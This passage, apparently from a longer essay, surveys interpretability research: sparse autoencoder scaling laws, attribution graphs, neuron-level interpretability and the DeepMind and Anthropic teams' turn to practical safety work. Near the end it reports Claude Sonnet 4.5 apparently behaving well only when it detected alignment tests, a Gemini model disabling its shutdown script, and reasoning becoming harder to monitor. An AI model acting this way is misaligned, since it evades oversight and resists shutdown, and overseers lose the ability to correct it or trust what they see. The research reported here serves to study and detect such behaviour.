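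*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting a single state-of-the-art autoencoder usually makes a model perform like one with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Studying circuits requires inserting several at once, which could make performance even worse. Gao agreed in a reply that the usual score gives "misleadingly big numbers". Nanda also agreed, but said that the right scaling curve for converting loss into compute is hard to find and that researchers don't know how to judge an autoencoder's quality.

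### How many prompts researchers can explain

A good score doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the explanation. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to follow the steps from a particular prompt to the model's answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

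Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify precisely. The cases they published were successes, and even in these they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs describe a replacement model with 30 million features, which imitates the original imperfectly, and they don't explain the attention patterns.

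A developer can apply a scaling law to every training run of the same kind. Attribution graphs succeed about one time in four, so they are better suited to investigating a puzzling answer than to establishing how a model generally behaves.

### Scaling laws for sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers now have scaling laws of their own. Gao and colleagues fitted one to autoencoders with n features, of which only k can be active for any token. They measured the squared error in the rebuilt activations, with 1 as the error from always guessing the average. For GPT-4, they found

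error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For a fixed k, this has the same shape as a scaling law for language models. If k is 32, it becomes

error = 0.20 + 1.49/n^0.163

The published constants give these predictions:

| Active features per token (k) | 1 million features | 16 million features | Unlimited features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
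| 128 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Someone building an autoencoder can use this. With 1 million features, 32 of them active, quadrupling the number of active features lowers the error more than increasing the total number of features 16-fold. Gao and colleagues also found that the highest workable learning rate falls as 1/√n, where n is the total number of features, and that the number of training tokens needed grows roughly as n^0.65. An autoencoder with 16 times as many features therefore needs about 6 times as many tokens. Compute per token also grows with n, so total training compute rises by a factor of about 100.

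These settings improve the autoencoder without changing GPT-4. They don't reliably make the autoencoder more useful, because researchers want more from it than a low error. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large autoencoder could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active feature, yet have no interesting structure. In their tests on the smaller GPT-2, increasing k made features harder to explain by simple patterns in the text, but improved two other measures of quality until k became too large. Gao and colleagues call aiming for the lowest loss "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders, because researchers want the features, whereas developers who train a language model want its predictions.

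*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar laws for autoencoders trained on numerical representations of scientific abstracts. Doubling the number of features reduced the error by 8% for astronomy and 9% for computer science. A survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025), includes these laws for autoencoders alongside those for language models, and stresses that larger language models need more features to reach the same error. Gao and colleagues found that adding features also brought smaller returns in larger models.

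The last column of the table is a bigger concern, because it shows the level below which adding features can't reduce the error. Gao and colleagues had not expected such a floor, and suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure or noise. In late 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion, writing that the error is significant and "shows no signs of going away".

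### What a law, an autoencoder and a circuit cost

Training autoencoders takes more compute than fitting a scaling law, which can take less than a thousandth of the compute of the training run it guides. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 autoencoder on activations from 40 billion tokens. OpenAI has not said how many numbers make up GPT-4's activations at each token, but if there are 10,000, the step that turns activations into features would take about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs over the autoencoder's training. That is around 35 times the compute Porian and colleagues used in the experiments for their scaling law, and it covers only one layer of one model. A developer who trains a new model has to train new autoencoders for it, whereas a scaling law carries over to later models of the same kind.

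Once someone has trained a replacement model, tracing a circuit takes little compute but a lot of skilled work. Researchers read the texts that activate each feature, name the features, group related ones by hand, and suppress the groups to check whether the model responds as the graph predicts. At the success rate Lindsey and colleagues report, researchers would have to do much of this work for about four prompts to get one satisfying graph.

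Describing features has become far cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that using language models to describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would have cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. Its own method would cost $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or $1,300 with Llama 3.1. At the Llama 3.1 price per feature, describing all 16 million features of GPT-4's autoencoder would cost about $14,000.

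Cheap descriptions of what a feature does can be inaccurate. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method gave a high score to a description that was too broad, covering every use of "stop".

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a small experiment on this problem. Researchers collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike but had different effects. In one case, two features were both active on the word "green", but only one influenced the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass. The other was about colour codes in programming.

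Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each of these deliberately difficult groups by how likely they were to affect the answer. On the researchers' scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance, using the standard description of each feature, which is the texts that most strongly activated it. Adding information about the words each feature promoted and the later features it influenced improved the score to 0.355, which still left many mistakes.

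Other tools don't produce a list of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method for turning activations directly into text. The company developed it because experts still have to interpret the outputs of earlier tools, such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Interpretability would become cheaper if researchers didn't need autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than the field has assumed. Cammarata helped produce some of the evidence for superposition, including a famous neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron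 detected a V shape that cats and cars share.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent muddle in what language-model neurons detect to how the neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Cammarata counts each extreme separately. In preliminary checks of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these extremes had one main job, and another 7% had two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model were interpretable. Better tools and changes in the models each account for part of the difference. Cammarata warns that the exact percentage depends on what counts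 as one job.

The essay also weakens the argument that interpretability comes at the expense of performance. When Cammarata retrained the image classifier with newer architectural improvements, keeping the same size and data, nearly every neuron in its last layer was easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Engineers had made these changes to help deep layers learn. If the result holds more widely, work on capabilities has accidentally made networks easier to understand, a spillover from capabilities to interpretability.

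Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed up with measurements on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Its imitations of neurons at their most active also undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing them.

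These results are encouraging, but the tests are fairly lenient. A description that is too broad, like the one covering every "stop", could still do well against random text. Tigges and colleagues report that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raises the model's loss by only 2.9%, and they call the effect on its capabilities modest. But for a model with Chinchilla's loss, a 2.9% increase is about 0.06, which by Besiroglu and colleagues' formula is like training with a sixth of the compute. The conversion is rough for a different model, but the weak activations that these descriptions leave out may matter more than the percentage suggests.

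According to *Media Monitor*, Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90% figure, because someone can know the main function of most neurons without knowing how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

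testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, admires Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. The post also goes back to the field's original purpose, which included anticipating harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has tried. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail in exactly those situations.

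### From a description to a tested change

AI agents can now do much of the work of describing a network. But capability spillover depends on the time and resources needed to turn a finding into a tested change, and agents directly affect only part of that.

Suppose it costs $10,000 to get one idea by studying a network closely, and $50,000 to train a model that tests the idea. If agents reduce the cost of the study to $100, the total falls from $60,000 to $50,100, a saving of 17%. If the test needs only a small model that costs $500 to train, the same reduction lowers the total from $10,500 to $600, a saving of 94%. Automated interpretability should therefore help most where cheap tests already exist, as they do for architectures that have to recall earlier text.

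Agents can run the tests too, as Anthropic's automated researchers did for alignment failures. But their success doesn't show that interpretability made the search more efficient, and tools for reading activations gave Karvonen and colleagues' agents no advantage. Tigges and colleagues' results are about describing and predicting neurons. So far, there is little public evidence of an agent studying a neuron and then using what it found to improve a model.

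### Two teams change direction

Many of the people with the best access to large models have stopped aiming for complete explanations. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why their team had changed direction. They say they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, their own and other people's. Existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour they most wanted to understand, such as long chains of reasoning and the actions of AI agents. They also wanted research that would be useful within about ten years, and preferably within two to five in case advanced AI arrived soon.

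The problem of measurement was a major reason for this. The team spent much of 2024 reducing the error of its autoencoders without knowing how low the error had to be for any particular purpose. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recalls learning little in the first half of that year. The team made more progress once it tested autoencoders on practical tasks. Autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", practical tests on current models that stand in for a longer-term safety goal.

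Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of the company's alignment tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. Researchers measured the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted that difference from its activations as it ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

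Anthropic's team announced its own change a year later, on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim to fully understand how networks work, but now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey points to the need to investigate real incidents, and is also concerned that people are becoming less able to supervise models by reading their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

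In 2025, the DeepMind team found written reasoning surprisingly useful. When a Gemini model disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its reasoning, saw that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and fixed the problem by rewording the prompt. If newer models write down less of what they compute, researchers will have to rely more on methods that read activations.

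Some people objected to DeepMind's decision. A commenter on the team's post argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that demanding a practical goal steers people away from important discoveries. Another replied that the same kind of curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. The history of scaling laws supports both arguments, since Kaplan describes that work as starting from a physicist's simple question.

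The two changes of direction partly support the maturity view. A leading team tried to explain networks completely and says its methods fell well short, and that shortfall could account for a lack of capability gains. Anthropic's announcement is weaker evidence of failure, because Lindsey emphasises how urgently safety work needs interpretability now.

But the maturity view also predicts that capability gains will come as understanding deepens, and these teams are now putting less effort into deepening it. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, says that Nanda sees no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. If Nanda is right, researchers may never reach the level of understanding that Bushnaq considers necessary for alignment, or see the capability gains he expects from it. Such forecasts call for caution, though, because Cammarata was also pessimistic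 for years before having a change of mind.

Safety researchers have meanwhile found uses for partial understanding. In tests of Sonnet 4.5, they uncovered misbehaviour without learning how to build a more capable model. If most of the field's successes are like this one, interpretability could become much more useful for safety while adding little to capabilities, as the structural view predicts.

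The new approach could also increase spillover. Researchers who choose practical tasks on current models, compare their methods with simple alternatives and keep whatever works are working much as capabilities researchers do. In one project that the DeepMind team supervised, researchers studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They found that an ordinary model could already backtrack and correct itself fairly well, but was bad at judging when to do so. When they let the reasoning model choose those moments and steered the ordinary model to backtrack, the ordinary model recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. A developer could use that finding to design better training for reasoning, but the experiment didn't save anyone the cost of training a reasoning model, because it needed an already trained one to decide when to backtrack.
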